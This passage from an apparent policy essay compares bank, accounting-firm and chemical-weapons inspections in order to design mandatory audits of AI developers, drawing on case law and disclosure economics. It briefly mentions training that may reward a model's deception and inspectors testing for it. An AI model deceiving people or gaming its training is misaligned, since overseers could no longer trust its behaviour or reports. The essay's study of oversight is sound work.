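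American law does require one disclosure after a costly bank failure. If the failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must investigate how the responsible agency supervised the bank. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which put the loss at about $16.1 billion, found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth and that examiners should have looked harder at the effect of rising interest rates. Automatic reviews make it difficult for a regulator to hide its own mistakes, though they come too late to help the people who lost money. A law on AI inspections could require a similar review whenever an incident causes more than a set amount of harm.

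### Changes to bank examination in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that an intruder had accessed staff emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances. In July 2026 the three agencies agreed on new procedures for a bank's most sensitive records, such as diagrams of its computer network. Examiners can read these records on the bank's premises or accept a redacted or summarised version, according to Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information*. The bank still can't simply withhold a record, and examiners can keep a copy if their superiors approve.

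This seems a sensible precedent for AI, where developers also fear that an inspector's computers will leak their secrets. It is less satisfactory for banks if an agency is breached. A binding rule requires a bank to report a serious breach to its regulator within 36 hours, but the agencies' promise to warn banks within 72 hours is unenforceable (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*).

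In June 2026, the FDIC proposed letting banks share confidential supervisory information with business partners without the agency's prior approval, as long as both sides sign a confidentiality agreement. This would help a bank that is negotiating a merger, but the public still wouldn't have access to the information.

Bank supervision is also becoming narrower. In August the OCC and FDIC finalised rules that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far back they look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). There is some support for this change in the record of Silicon Valley Bank, where only seven of the 31 open findings directly concerned liquidity or interest rates and many of the others were about information technology. But the findings about the bank's board and risk programme also mattered, and an examiner looking only for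 financial losses might have raised them even later.

Nearly 200 more banks may qualify for examinations every 18 months instead of every 12, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. In June, the Federal Reserve reported that about 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets were well managed, a sharp rise from 2024. It had revised its rating system in the meantime (Campbell 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*), so the rise is weak evidence that the banks had improved. Outsiders can't check individual cases because the agencies publish only pooled ratings.

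### How the accounting board inspects auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies. It inspects those with more than 100 such clients annually and smaller ones at least every three years. To inspect firms abroad, it needs the cooperation of foreign governments, which China withheld for years.

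Inspectors read parts of the files from some of the firm's audits. They choose mainly risky audits and add some at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. The board's chair, Jim Logothetis, calls this a "non-statistical sample", CFO Brew reports. If inspectors find serious faults in a third of the files they read, that doesn't mean a third of all the firm's audits are faulty.

The board immediately publishes the first part of its report, which describes faults in individual audits without naming the clients. The second part is confidential at first and criticises the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains staff or checks their independence. Under the Act, the board must keep these criticisms private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

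According to the PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), the firm submits evidence of what it has changed, the staff make a recommendation, and the board decides whether the firm has addressed each criticism. The firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, to review an unfavorable decision. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the board publishes the criticism.

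The staff apply five criteria, which can be put as questions about the firm's remedy:

- Does it change what the firm was doing before?
- Does it address the actual criticism?
- Is its design adequate?
- Did the firm put it into practice within the 12 months?
- Does it work, or is there good reason to expect that it will?

A firm can pass without completely solving the problem. The board looks for good faith and "reasonable progress", and a strong effort can count in the firm's favour even if the next inspection finds the same kind of fault. When a criticism recurs, the staff expect more and may reject training sessions and internal memos as insufficient. Some leniency is reasonable, because a large firm may need more than a year to change how thousands of people work. But a client can't take the absence of a published criticism as proof that the firm's quality controls are sound.

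#### How often the private findings come out

The largest firms have repeatedly failed this test. In February 2025 the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte and Grant Thornton from its 2021 inspections, the fourth time in a row for both firms, according to Thomson Reuters. The next month it published criticisms of EY from its 2020 inspections, after doing the same for 2018 and 2019, Ho reports for the same publisher. It expanded one published report in this way on 26 March 2026 and two more on 1 September (PCAOB, 2026).

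These counts don't give a failure rate, because they leave out the firms that received private criticisms and resolved them. They show that the board carries out its threat to publish, even against firms as large as Deloitte and EY. But publicity evidently did not make these firms fix their quality controls to the board's satisfaction by the next inspection, since the board published criticisms of them again.

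The public also waits much longer than 12 months. The EY findings came out more than four years after the 2020 inspection cycle began, and companies choosing an auditor in the meantime could not read the criticisms. Ho and Thomson Reuters both say the process can drag on, partly because the firm and the PCAOB negotiate over the remedy. By the time findings are published, the firm may have changed. The board warned in its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* that publication does not show what a firm did after the 12-month period.

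#### A change that could move findings out of sight

Logothetis wants inspectors to focus less on individual audits and more on firms' quality controls, and to use firms' internal assessments to identify which clients deserve scrutiny, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could help inspectors find problems they would miss by reading only a handful of files, and Logothetis says it might lead to more inspections of individual audits. Relying on firms' assessments would also give firms some indirect influence over which files inspectors read.

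A new standard, QC 1000, supports this plan by requiring firms to design quality controls and report on them to the board every year. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it voted to ease some of the standard's requirements (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*), and the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November. The standard was due to take effect on 15 December.

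The shift could keep more inspection findings from the public without any change in the law. The board publishes faults in individual audits immediately but must withhold criticisms of quality controls for at least a year, and inspectors may produce more of those criticisms if they concentrate on quality controls. The board seems aware that its reports may need to change. In 2026 it asked for comments on what inspection information would be most useful under the new approach, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

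### Applying the design to an AI developer's incident log

Brundage and colleagues propose an AI counterpart to the PCAOB that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The PCAOB's disclosure rule could also work for inspections of developers themselves. It could apply, for example, to a training-incident log, in which a developer records each serious problem during training, when staff noticed it, and what they changed. The right-hand column of the table shows a hypothetical design that borrows from both regimes.

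| | Bank examination | Inspection of audit firms | Inspection of a training-incident log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Mostly the agencies, partly from compulsory fees on banks | Public companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee | All large developers, through a compulsory fee |
| **Who chooses the files** | Examiners | Inspectors | Inspectors, who also search outside the log |
| **Can the firm redact?** | Not on its own authority | The board decides what to protect in the public report | Not from inspectors; the regulator rules on public redactions |
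| **What the public sees first** | Pooled ratings | Faults in individual audits | The number and severity of incidents, and whether the log was complete |
| **What triggers further disclosure** | Usually a formal enforcement order | Failure to address a criticism within 12 months | Failure to fix a problem within 90 days, or immediate danger |
| **What follows a bad finding** | A demand to fix it, then possible downgrades and enforcement | A chance to fix it in private | A chance to fix it in private, then publication and limits on new training runs |

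Suppose a developer accidentally grades a model's written reasoning during training, as OpenAI once did. An engineer notices and removes the faulty environment, but nobody records the mistake in the log. An inspector who read only the log would never learn about it. The law would therefore have to define which incidents belong in the log and make the developer keep the underlying records. It would also have to let inspectors search code changes, monitoring alerts and staff messages for incidents missing from the log. METR used a similar cross-check to find the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts.

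The inspector would describe the omission in a private report to the developer and the regulator. The developer could correct factual errors but would have no control over the conclusions. If the record contained a valuable training method, the inspector could read it on site, as bank examiners can now read banks' network diagrams.

The developer would then have 90 days to fix the problem, rather than the accounting board's 12 months, because a developer could train and release another model within a year. Under the board's criteria, an email reminding engineers to be careful would probably not be enough. The developer could instead install an automatic check, deliberately repeat the grading mistake in a small training run, and show the inspector that the check stops the mistake and logs it.

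If the regulator accepted the remedy, the details would stay private. Otherwise it would publish the criticism, removing only what would expose a real trade secret or help an attacker. The law could make publication automatic on a fixed date unless the regulator had approved the remedy, which would prevent delays like the one in the EY case. A slow regulator might then harm a developer, so the public notice should disclose if the regulator had not yet decided and include the developer's response.

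Publication alone might not persuade a developer to fix a serious problem if it expects to profit from its next model, so the law could also stop it from starting another large training run until it had fixed the problem. Setting this consequence in advance would make inspectors less likely to keep collecting evidence without acting, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. The regulator would need the power to publish sooner if a dangerous model were already in use, as ICAO can when it finds a significant safety concern.

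### What finance has that AI auditing still lacks

Bank examiners and accounting inspectors work from detailed manuals and standards developed over many years. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that standards for outside assessment of AI are only beginning to emerge. An inspector could establish that a developer had failed to log an incident, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer had corrected the model properly, because researchers have not settled how much correction during training is acceptable.

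The first inspections should focus on questions with fairly clear answers, such as whether the log is complete and whether the developer did what it promised. Publishing a disputed judgement about a model's motives after 90 days could damage a developer unfairly, and the publication rule would lose credibility if experts later rejected the finding.

Trained staff would also be scarce. When supervision of Silicon Valley Bank intensified, the San Francisco office asked for 12 more people to form a team of 20. An AI regulator would have to recruit from a small group of specialists, many of whom work, or recently worked, for the developers. Even experienced examiners with settled standards can misjudge a firm. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners used a common measure of stable funding that made its deposits look safer than they were, because it did not reflect how many came from large, uninsured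 accounts.

The case for secrecy also differs between AI developers and banks. A bad report could cost a developer customers, but it would not ordinarily force the company to repay most of its funding within two days. Developers have stronger grounds for protecting training methods and details of hazardous capabilities, but a regulator can often remove these from a report and leave the criticism intact. The regulator could therefore publish more about a developer than supervisors publish about a bank.

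A publication rule could still discourage engineers from recording problems. To counter this, the law could penalise failing to record an incident more heavily than the incident itself, and protect employees who report a missing entry. Inspectors would have to treat a long log as possible evidence of careful monitoring, and examine especially closely any developer that reported almost nothing.

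## How does a firm differ from a state as the party being audited?

An AI developer should be easier to audit than a government. A government can leave an inspection treaty by giving notice, and inspectors have only the powers it has accepted. A firm such as Deloitte can't withdraw from American law, and the countries where it does business can fine it, search its offices or close it.

Some other differences favour the firm. It can often choose its auditor and decide whether to rehire that auditor. It also has constitutional rights against inspectors, which a government has never needed because it can refuse inspection. A firm can gain some of that power to refuse if its government decides that the firm's records are a matter of national security.

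### Moving the work abroad

A state can't move its airports or prisons, but a developer could train a model in a country with weaker rules and keep the records there. Moving would only partly help, because some laws apply wherever a company sells its product. The EU's AI Act covers developers that put a model on the European market, even if they trained it elsewhere, so a developer can escape the Commission's fines only by giving up its European customers. Moving would work better for a company that uses a model only internally, since it would have no sales of that model to lose.

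A government may also hesitate to use its strongest powers. Closing a large developer would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, possibly including the government's own departments. A regulator is more likely to impose a fine or delay a release, and a developer can weigh either penalty against the value of what it is hiding.

### Competitors and investors

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997), sets out how one government can demand an inspection of a site in another's territory. The requesting government must identify the site, state which rule it suspects the other of breaking, and supply the information behind its suspicion. It can also name an observer. States tolerate this partly because each can demand the same of the others.

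AI developers would also be well-informed accusers, since they train similar models and hire one another's staff. But a developer would profit if an inspection delayed a rival's release, and an observer from a competing company could learn the rival's methods. A regulator could accept tips from competitors, check the evidence before ordering an inspection, and keep the competitors out of the inspection.

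A firm's prospective investors want to know about hidden risks, while its current shareholders may prefer that a bad finding stay private. States have no shareholders, but their trading partners can put similar pressure on them, as they do in aviation.

### Choosing, paying and hiring the inspector

Chemical weapons inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, the OPCW sends each government a list of proposed inspectors. The government has 30 days to reject names and can object to others later, but it can't remove anyone from an inspection team after it receives notice of that inspection. The OPCW decides which of the remaining inspectors to send. While they are in the country, inspectors have diplomatic immunity, nobody may seize their papers, and they may not do business for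 profit.

AI evaluators have much less protection than treaty inspectors. The developer usually chooses them and can sue them if they break a nondisclosure agreement. It can also offer an evaluator's best researcher a job at a salary a nonprofit can't match, and the prospect of such an offer might make a researcher more cautious. Treaty inspectors often come from national agencies and later return to them, but a Brazilian inspector who visits a plant in Japan doesn't usually hope to work for the Japanese government.

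A law could adapt the OPCW's list for AI. A regulator would approve a group of auditors, let the developer reject a few of them in advance, and assign one of the rest. The law could also protect auditors from lawsuits over reports they made in good faith, and bar them from working for a developer until a year or two after they inspect it. That ban would probably lead some of the few specialists in the field to refuse to become auditors.

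### When an American inspector can enter without consent

On 11 September 1975, a workplace safety inspector asked to see the employees' area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Bill Barlow, who ran it, asked whether anyone had complained about his company. Nobody had, and the agency had picked the company through its ordinary selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant, and when the inspector didn't have one, he turned him away.

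In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld a business owner's refusal to admit a safety inspector without a warrant. The court ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. But it made the warrant fairly easy to get. The agency only has to show that it used reasonable standards to select the business, not that the business has broken a rule. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

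Some industries don't get even this protection. In the US Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger*, a 1987 case about a junkyard that police had searched without a warrant, the judges allowed such inspections of "closely regulated" businesses on three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
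- The law does the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting when, where and what officials may inspect.

The judges also quoted an earlier warning that it would be absurd to exempt a new industry with enormous potential dangers, such as nuclear power, merely because its regulation was recent. A government could use this argument to inspect AI developers without warrants.

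The argument became harder to win after the US Supreme Court's decision in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles had let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand and arrest anyone who refused. The Court struck this down by five votes to four. It noted that in 45 years it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels didn't qualify, partly because they are not intrinsically dangerous. Little concludes in *Opinion analysis* that the decision appears to restrict the exception for such industries.

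A court would probably not consider AI a closely regulated industry yet, although a developer whose models could help someone build a weapon is easier to call dangerous than a hotel. American law regulates AI developers much less closely than New York regulated its junkyards, whose owners needed a licence and had to record every vehicle and part they bought or sold. Congress might not be able to solve this by making developers accept searches as a condition of a licence. In a later case summarised by animallaw.info, an appeals court revived a challenge to a law that allegedly made businesses give up their Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence.

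An AI auditor will usually want records more than a surprise visit. Under *Patel*, an official can demand them in writing through an administrative subpoena, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. The company can be penalized for refusing only after it has had a chance to raise its objections with a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative law judge. The Court expected objections to be rare, but a developer with a valuable training method to protect has more reason to object than a hotel asked for its guest list.

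Police who reasonably suspect that a hotel will tamper with its register can guard the register until the hearing. An AI regulator can't guard every server, so it would need the power to make a developer lock or copy its logs as soon as a subpoena arrives.

These constitutional rules restrict governments but not evaluators whom a developer has invited in. The audits required by Illinois from 2028 share features with both cases, because the developer hires a private auditor but must by law give the auditor access. It is unclear whether a court would treat that auditor as acting for the state.

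### What employees can tell an inspector

The safety law in Barlow's case authorised inspectors to question employees privately. Under the chemical treaty, inspectors can interview anyone at a plant, but only with government representatives in the room. The representatives can object that a question is irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the government receives the question in writing, and the inspectors can note any refusal in their report.

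Governments can also punish people who talk to outsiders far more severely than firms can. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A developer can deter employees by threatening to fire or sue them, but the law can limit its power to do so. The judges in *Barlow's* pointed out that employees remained free to report violations and that the government could use their reports without needing a warrant.

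Private interviews with employees are one of the main advantages of auditing a firm rather than a state, but current agreements restrict them. OpenAI's limits on Apollo's conversations with staff resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on interviews more than American workplace law. A mandatory audit could restore private interviews and protect employees who speak to the auditor.

### Incriminating records and trade secrets

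American corporations, unlike individuals, have no right to refuse to give evidence against themselves, as the Supreme Court established in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court added that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him. A developer would therefore have to surrender a memo showing that it broke the law, but an engineer could still refuse to testify about her own part in it if she might face prosecution. This makes written records especially valuable to an inspector, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to write less down.

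Trade secrets have stronger protection. Pesticide makers must give the US Environmental Protection Agency test data before they can sell a product, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. The company sued over a law that let the agency publish safety data and use them to judge competitors' applications. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, which the government can't take without paying. Whether the government owed Monsanto anything depended on the rules in force when the company submitted the data.

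| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Could the government owe compensation for publishing them? |
|---|---|---|
| **Before 22 October 1972** | No explicit promise | No |
| **22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978** | Explicit confidentiality for trade secrets | Yes |
| **After 30 September 1978** | The agency could disclose safety data | No |

The Court would not block publication even for the middle period, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. A legislature that wants to publish findings about AI should therefore set the terms before developers hand over their records. If it promises secrecy to win their cooperation and later decides to publish, it may have to compensate them.

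The 1978 pesticide law also allowed the agency to disclose safety data, but to reveal manufacturing methods only if this was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. An AI law could make a similarly sensible distinction, with test results and incidents published and training methods normally kept secret.

Monsanto provided the data in return for permission to sell its pesticides, but an AI developer doesn't need a federal licence to sell a model. This could make an AI disclosure law more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. An AI law would be safer if it made public the auditor's conclusions but not the training methods.

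Companies have similar rights in the European Union. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has let the Commission inspect premises without a judge's prior approval, as long as courts can review the inspection afterwards. In *Orkem* (1989), the court held that a company must produce existing documents even if they reveal a breach, but need not give answers that would amount to an admission. The same rule would probably apply to the AI Office's requests. Officials must protect the trade secrets they see, but a company can't withhold a document from them just because it contains trade secrets.

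### Chemical inspectors in private plants

Many chemicals that could go into a weapon also have ordinary uses, so OPCW inspectors have to visit private factories. The factory owner's government, not the owner, agreed to the treaty, and it has to make sure the inspectors are let in.

American law therefore adds a second consent. After the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the government sends the plant written notice within six hours, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The owner then has four hours to consent. Under the US Code, the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". Consent gives inspectors access to the whole plant, to staff for interviews, and to the records they need.

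If the owner refuses, the Commerce Department bureau that escorts the inspectors (BIS) seeks an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, which follows another government's accusation, BIS instead helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. The US Code makes it unlawful to refuse entry wilfully, so the owner presumably can no longer refuse once a judge issues the warrant.

The treaty sets a timetable for challenge inspections. At a site that the government has not declared, it runs as follows:

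| Time from the inspectors' arrival in the country | What must happen |
|---|---|
| **At least 12 hours before** | The OPCW tells the government which site the inspectors will visit |
| **Within 12 hours** | The government starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| **Within 24 hours** | The government accepts the proposed boundary or suggests another |
| **Within 36 hours** | The inspectors reach the boundary, where they can watch the exits and take samples of air and soil |
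| **Within 108 hours** | The government lets them inside |

The government can't exclude a building by disputing the boundary, because any alternative it proposes must contain the whole area the accuser named. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours, the government's boundary applies.

Inside the plant, the inspectors and the government negotiate managed access. The government can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals or their traces, which keeps the plant's other chemistry secret. It can also let the inspectors enter only a set number of buildings, which they choose, or let only one inspector into a particular room.

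The government can restrict access to protect national security and can take account of constitutional limits on searches and property, so the treaty accommodates the rights that Barlow won. But the government may not use these reasons to hide a violation. If it gives inspectors less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve their suspicion another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the doorway.

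After a routine inspection, the OPCW's inspectors complete a factual report within ten days and keep it confidential. The government can attach comments. If the facts suggest a violation, the director-general must inform the OPCW's executive council, which represents the member governments.

No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the timetable would work against a state with something to hide. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, which the treaty does not allow. A private plant could benefit from this exception but could not invoke it.

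### China's audit files

In the dispute over Chinese audit files, the Chinese government used its power to refuse inspections on behalf of private firms. Accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms abroad, must admit inspectors from the American accounting board. China, citing sovereignty and state secrets, forbade its firms to give their files to foreign regulators without permission, so a firm in Shanghai couldn't obey American law without breaking Chinese law.

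The American board had little power over the Chinese government, so Congress put pressure on the companies. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, a company would lose its listing on American stock exchanges if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. China wanted these companies to be able to raise money in New York, and the law set a deadline for it to decide whether to allow the inspections.

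The two sides agreed on 26 August 2022 that the board could choose firms and files without consulting Chinese officials, read complete files and interview staff. The board accepted view-only procedures for some sensitive material, such as personal data. That autumn, more than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. It later reported serious faults in seven of the eight audits, so the files contained problems investors would have wanted to know about.

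Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, but their departure also reduced the number of sensitive files American inspectors could request. The threat of delisting secured access to the companies that stayed, but the companies whose files China most wanted to protect may have left.

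### When a developer's records become a national asset

On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended the models for every customer because blocking only foreign nationals would have been difficult, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

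The order concerned the models rather than records about them, but evaluators need to run a model to test it. Read literally, the order would have stopped the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office from running the models. If the Commission had demanded an evaluation that week, Anthropic would have had to break an American order or risk a European fine. The Chinese accounting firms faced a similar choice between two governments.

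Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer only if its failure was intentional or negligent. A developer could plausibly argue that its government had left it no choice, which would give it some of a state's protection against foreign inspectors. A developer that wanted to avoid an embarrassing audit might even welcome that protection.

A developer could become weaker in relation to its own government. RUSI notes that the US government had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and argues that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse a request for access. A classified threshold determines which models fall under the voluntary government review set up in June, whereas the European Commission's powers have a published legal basis. If a government treats a developer's records as a national asset, the government rather than the developer decides who may see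 them.

Officials could protect AI records through export controls, as in June, or by classifying them. Evaluators such as METR might then need security clearances and have to submit their reports to the government before publishing them. Some secrecy would be justified, for example about a model's ability to attack military networks. But classification could hide a developer's failure to follow its safety policy, which foreign users of its models have a legitimate interest in knowing about.

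The European Union could try the approach that worked with China, since the Commission can already keep a model off the European market in urgent cases. But the EU would be in a weaker position than Congress was, because European businesses would lose access to the model, Washington might retaliate, and no law sets an automatic deadline for the two sides to reach an agreement. RUSI argues that shared standards for access would help developers resist government pressure. Such standards would also make it easier to tell when a security restriction went further than usual.

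### Which treaty methods work for a developer?

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced AI, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Of the treaty inspection methods that would suit AI developers well, managed access is probably the most useful. It requires a party that withholds something to answer the inspector's question another way. If OpenAI withheld a set of rollouts from Apollo, for example, it would have to offer another test of whether training had rewarded deception. OpenAI's current agreement lets Apollo tell readers that something was withheld but doesn't require OpenAI to offer an alternative.

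An AI inspector could also use a narrow test like the one chemical inspectors use, which shows whether a sample contains a banned substance and little else. Apollo's proposed search of training data is similar, except that the developer runs it. Chemical inspectors bring approved equipment to the plant, and an AI inspector would likewise need to control the search software.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection timetable would not work for AI developers' records. A chemical plant can't easily remove every trace of a banned substance in the four and a half days before inspectors enter, but an engineer can delete a log in seconds. The treaty also exempts people and their private cars from searches when they leave a site, so someone could carry out a copy of the log in a pocket. Sites may log off their computers to protect secrets. Inspectors can still see a chemical plant's tanks when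 this happens, but at an AI company it would hide almost everything they had come to see. Developers would have to preserve their records continuously, with copies or digital fingerprints held by someone else, so that an inspector could detect later changes.

Treaty confidentiality is also a poor model for a law on domestic firms. The torture-prevention committee offers governments confidentiality in exchange for deep access, but a legislature doesn't need a developer's consent. It can require access and decide separately what to publish, and it should keep information secret only when the harm from releasing it would justify the secrecy. If a foreign government protects the developer, inspectors again need a state's agreement and may have to accept more secrecy to get it.

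## Does compulsion change what auditors find?

A law that forces a developer to open its records is worthwhile only if auditors learn things they would otherwise have missed. Nobody has audited the same AI developers both with their consent and under compulsion, so the evidence has to come from economic theory and other industries. The theory begins with a fairly good argument that compulsion is unnecessary.

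### Why firms might disclose without a law

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box. The seller can withhold information but can't lie, and buyers can count the apples later at no cost. If he announces "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. He therefore does best by stating the true number.

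Competing sellers face the same pressure. The seller with the most apples says so to distinguish itself from the rest, which lowers buyers' opinion of those still silent. The next-best seller then has a reason to speak, and so on down to the seller with the fewest. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman thought the competitive case fairly obvious and was more struck that even a monopolist would tell the whole truth.

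Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can hide any of several pieces of data about his product but can't misreport them. If the customer can tell that something is missing, she assumes the worst about it, so the salesman's best strategy is to show her everything.

If AI developers behaved this way, the safest one would invite an auditor first and the others would follow, until only the worst still refused. Governments would only have to punish lying. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that this result depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful.

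It also depends on claims that are easy to check, such as Grossman's example of a diamond's weight. A patient cannot verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that training did not reward deception is closer to the doctor's claim. An audit can make the developer's claim easier to check, but only for readers who trust the auditor and know how much the developer removed from the report.

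### How silence becomes safe

Managers often withhold information that would move their company's share price, even when releasing it wouldn't harm the business. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why. In his best-known model, investors can't be sure that a manager has any news to release, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none.

A change to the apple example shows how much this lets a seller hide. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and there is a 25 percent chance the seller never counted them. If he gives no number, buyers will estimate that the box holds about 33 apples, so a seller who has counted will disclose his number only if it is higher than that. Half of the boxes sold without a number are uncounted and hold 50 apples on average, while the other half hold about 17, which gives the overall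 average of 33 that buyers expect. If the chance that the seller never counted drops to 1 percent, he benefits from hiding his number only when it is below about 9.

In the model in Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors may find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news must be for the firm to withhold it. Readers of an AI audit similarly need to know which developers the auditor approached. Readers of METR's 2026 pilot could not know this, because a company could at first withdraw in secret.

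An example with invented numbers shows how silent withdrawals affect the findings. Suppose 60 of 200 firms have a serious safety problem. An auditor invites 100 firms at random, 30 of which have a problem. Fifteen of those 30 withdraw before the auditor reports, and the other 85 invited firms stay.

| Group | Firms | Firms with a problem | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stayed in the audit** | 85 | 15 | 18% |
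| **Left the audit** | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| **Never invited** | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| **Absent for either reason** | 115 | 45 | 39% |
| **All firms** | 200 | 60 | 30% |

If firms can leave silently, outsiders can't tell them apart from firms the auditor never invited, so they should put the chance that each absent firm has a problem at 39 percent. This is unfair to the 100 uninvited firms, which have done nothing to deserve more suspicion than the 30 percent average. If refusals are public, outsiders can be certain that each firm that left has a problem, and their estimate for each uninvited firm returns to 30 percent.

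A pooled summary of the audit would show that 18 percent of participants had a serious problem. That figure would be accurate for the participants but far too low for the whole industry, where the true share is 30 percent. Examining the 85 participants more thoroughly wouldn't correct the underestimate. If the law had made all 100 invited firms stay, the auditor would have found problems at 30 of them.

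Some sound firms would also refuse, perhaps over cost or trade secrets. If 7 of the 70 sound firms invited did so, a firm that publicly refused would have about a 68 percent chance of having a problem. A refusal would therefore justify an inspection, but it wouldn't prove that anything is wrong.

Making refusals public could also change which firms take part. A firm with a problem gains little from refusing if everyone knows it refused. It may even prefer to take part if the auditor names the participants but pools the findings, since outsiders would then put its chance of having a problem at 18 percent. But readers of the pooled findings still couldn't tell which participants had problems.

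Some firms also withhold good news. Harbaugh and To (2005) found in *False Modesty* that among those with good news, the weakest have the most incentive to report it, so announcing it can make someone look bad. Their evidence includes whether university teachers call themselves "Doctor" or "Professor" in their voicemail greetings. A developer with a strong record might see little benefit in advertising that it passed an easy audit. A legal requirement to disclose the result can help such a developer, because nobody would take the disclosure for boasting.

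Percentages like these would mean little for leading AI developers because there are so few of them. The direction of the error still matters, because if one developer in a group of five withdrew without announcing it, the report could lose its most important finding.

### When the audited party stops choosing the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required pollution audits since 1996. Its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report by a certified auditor, who visits three times to measure the plant's air and water pollution. A plant that files no report risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But the plant chose and paid its auditor, as AI developers will in Illinois from 2028.

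Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years, and chose 233 of them at random for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements.
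- Engineering colleges measured a random 20 percent of the readings again, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants continued under the old rules. The experiment shows what happens to mandatory audits when the audited party loses control of the auditor. It can't show whether mandatory audits find more than voluntary ones, because audits were compulsory for both groups.

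Under the old rules, the audits were nearly useless. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements alone would have cost at most plants. Some auditors apparently reported readings they had not taken. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 percent exceeded it in repeat measurements. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants as just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent were in that range in the repeat measurements.

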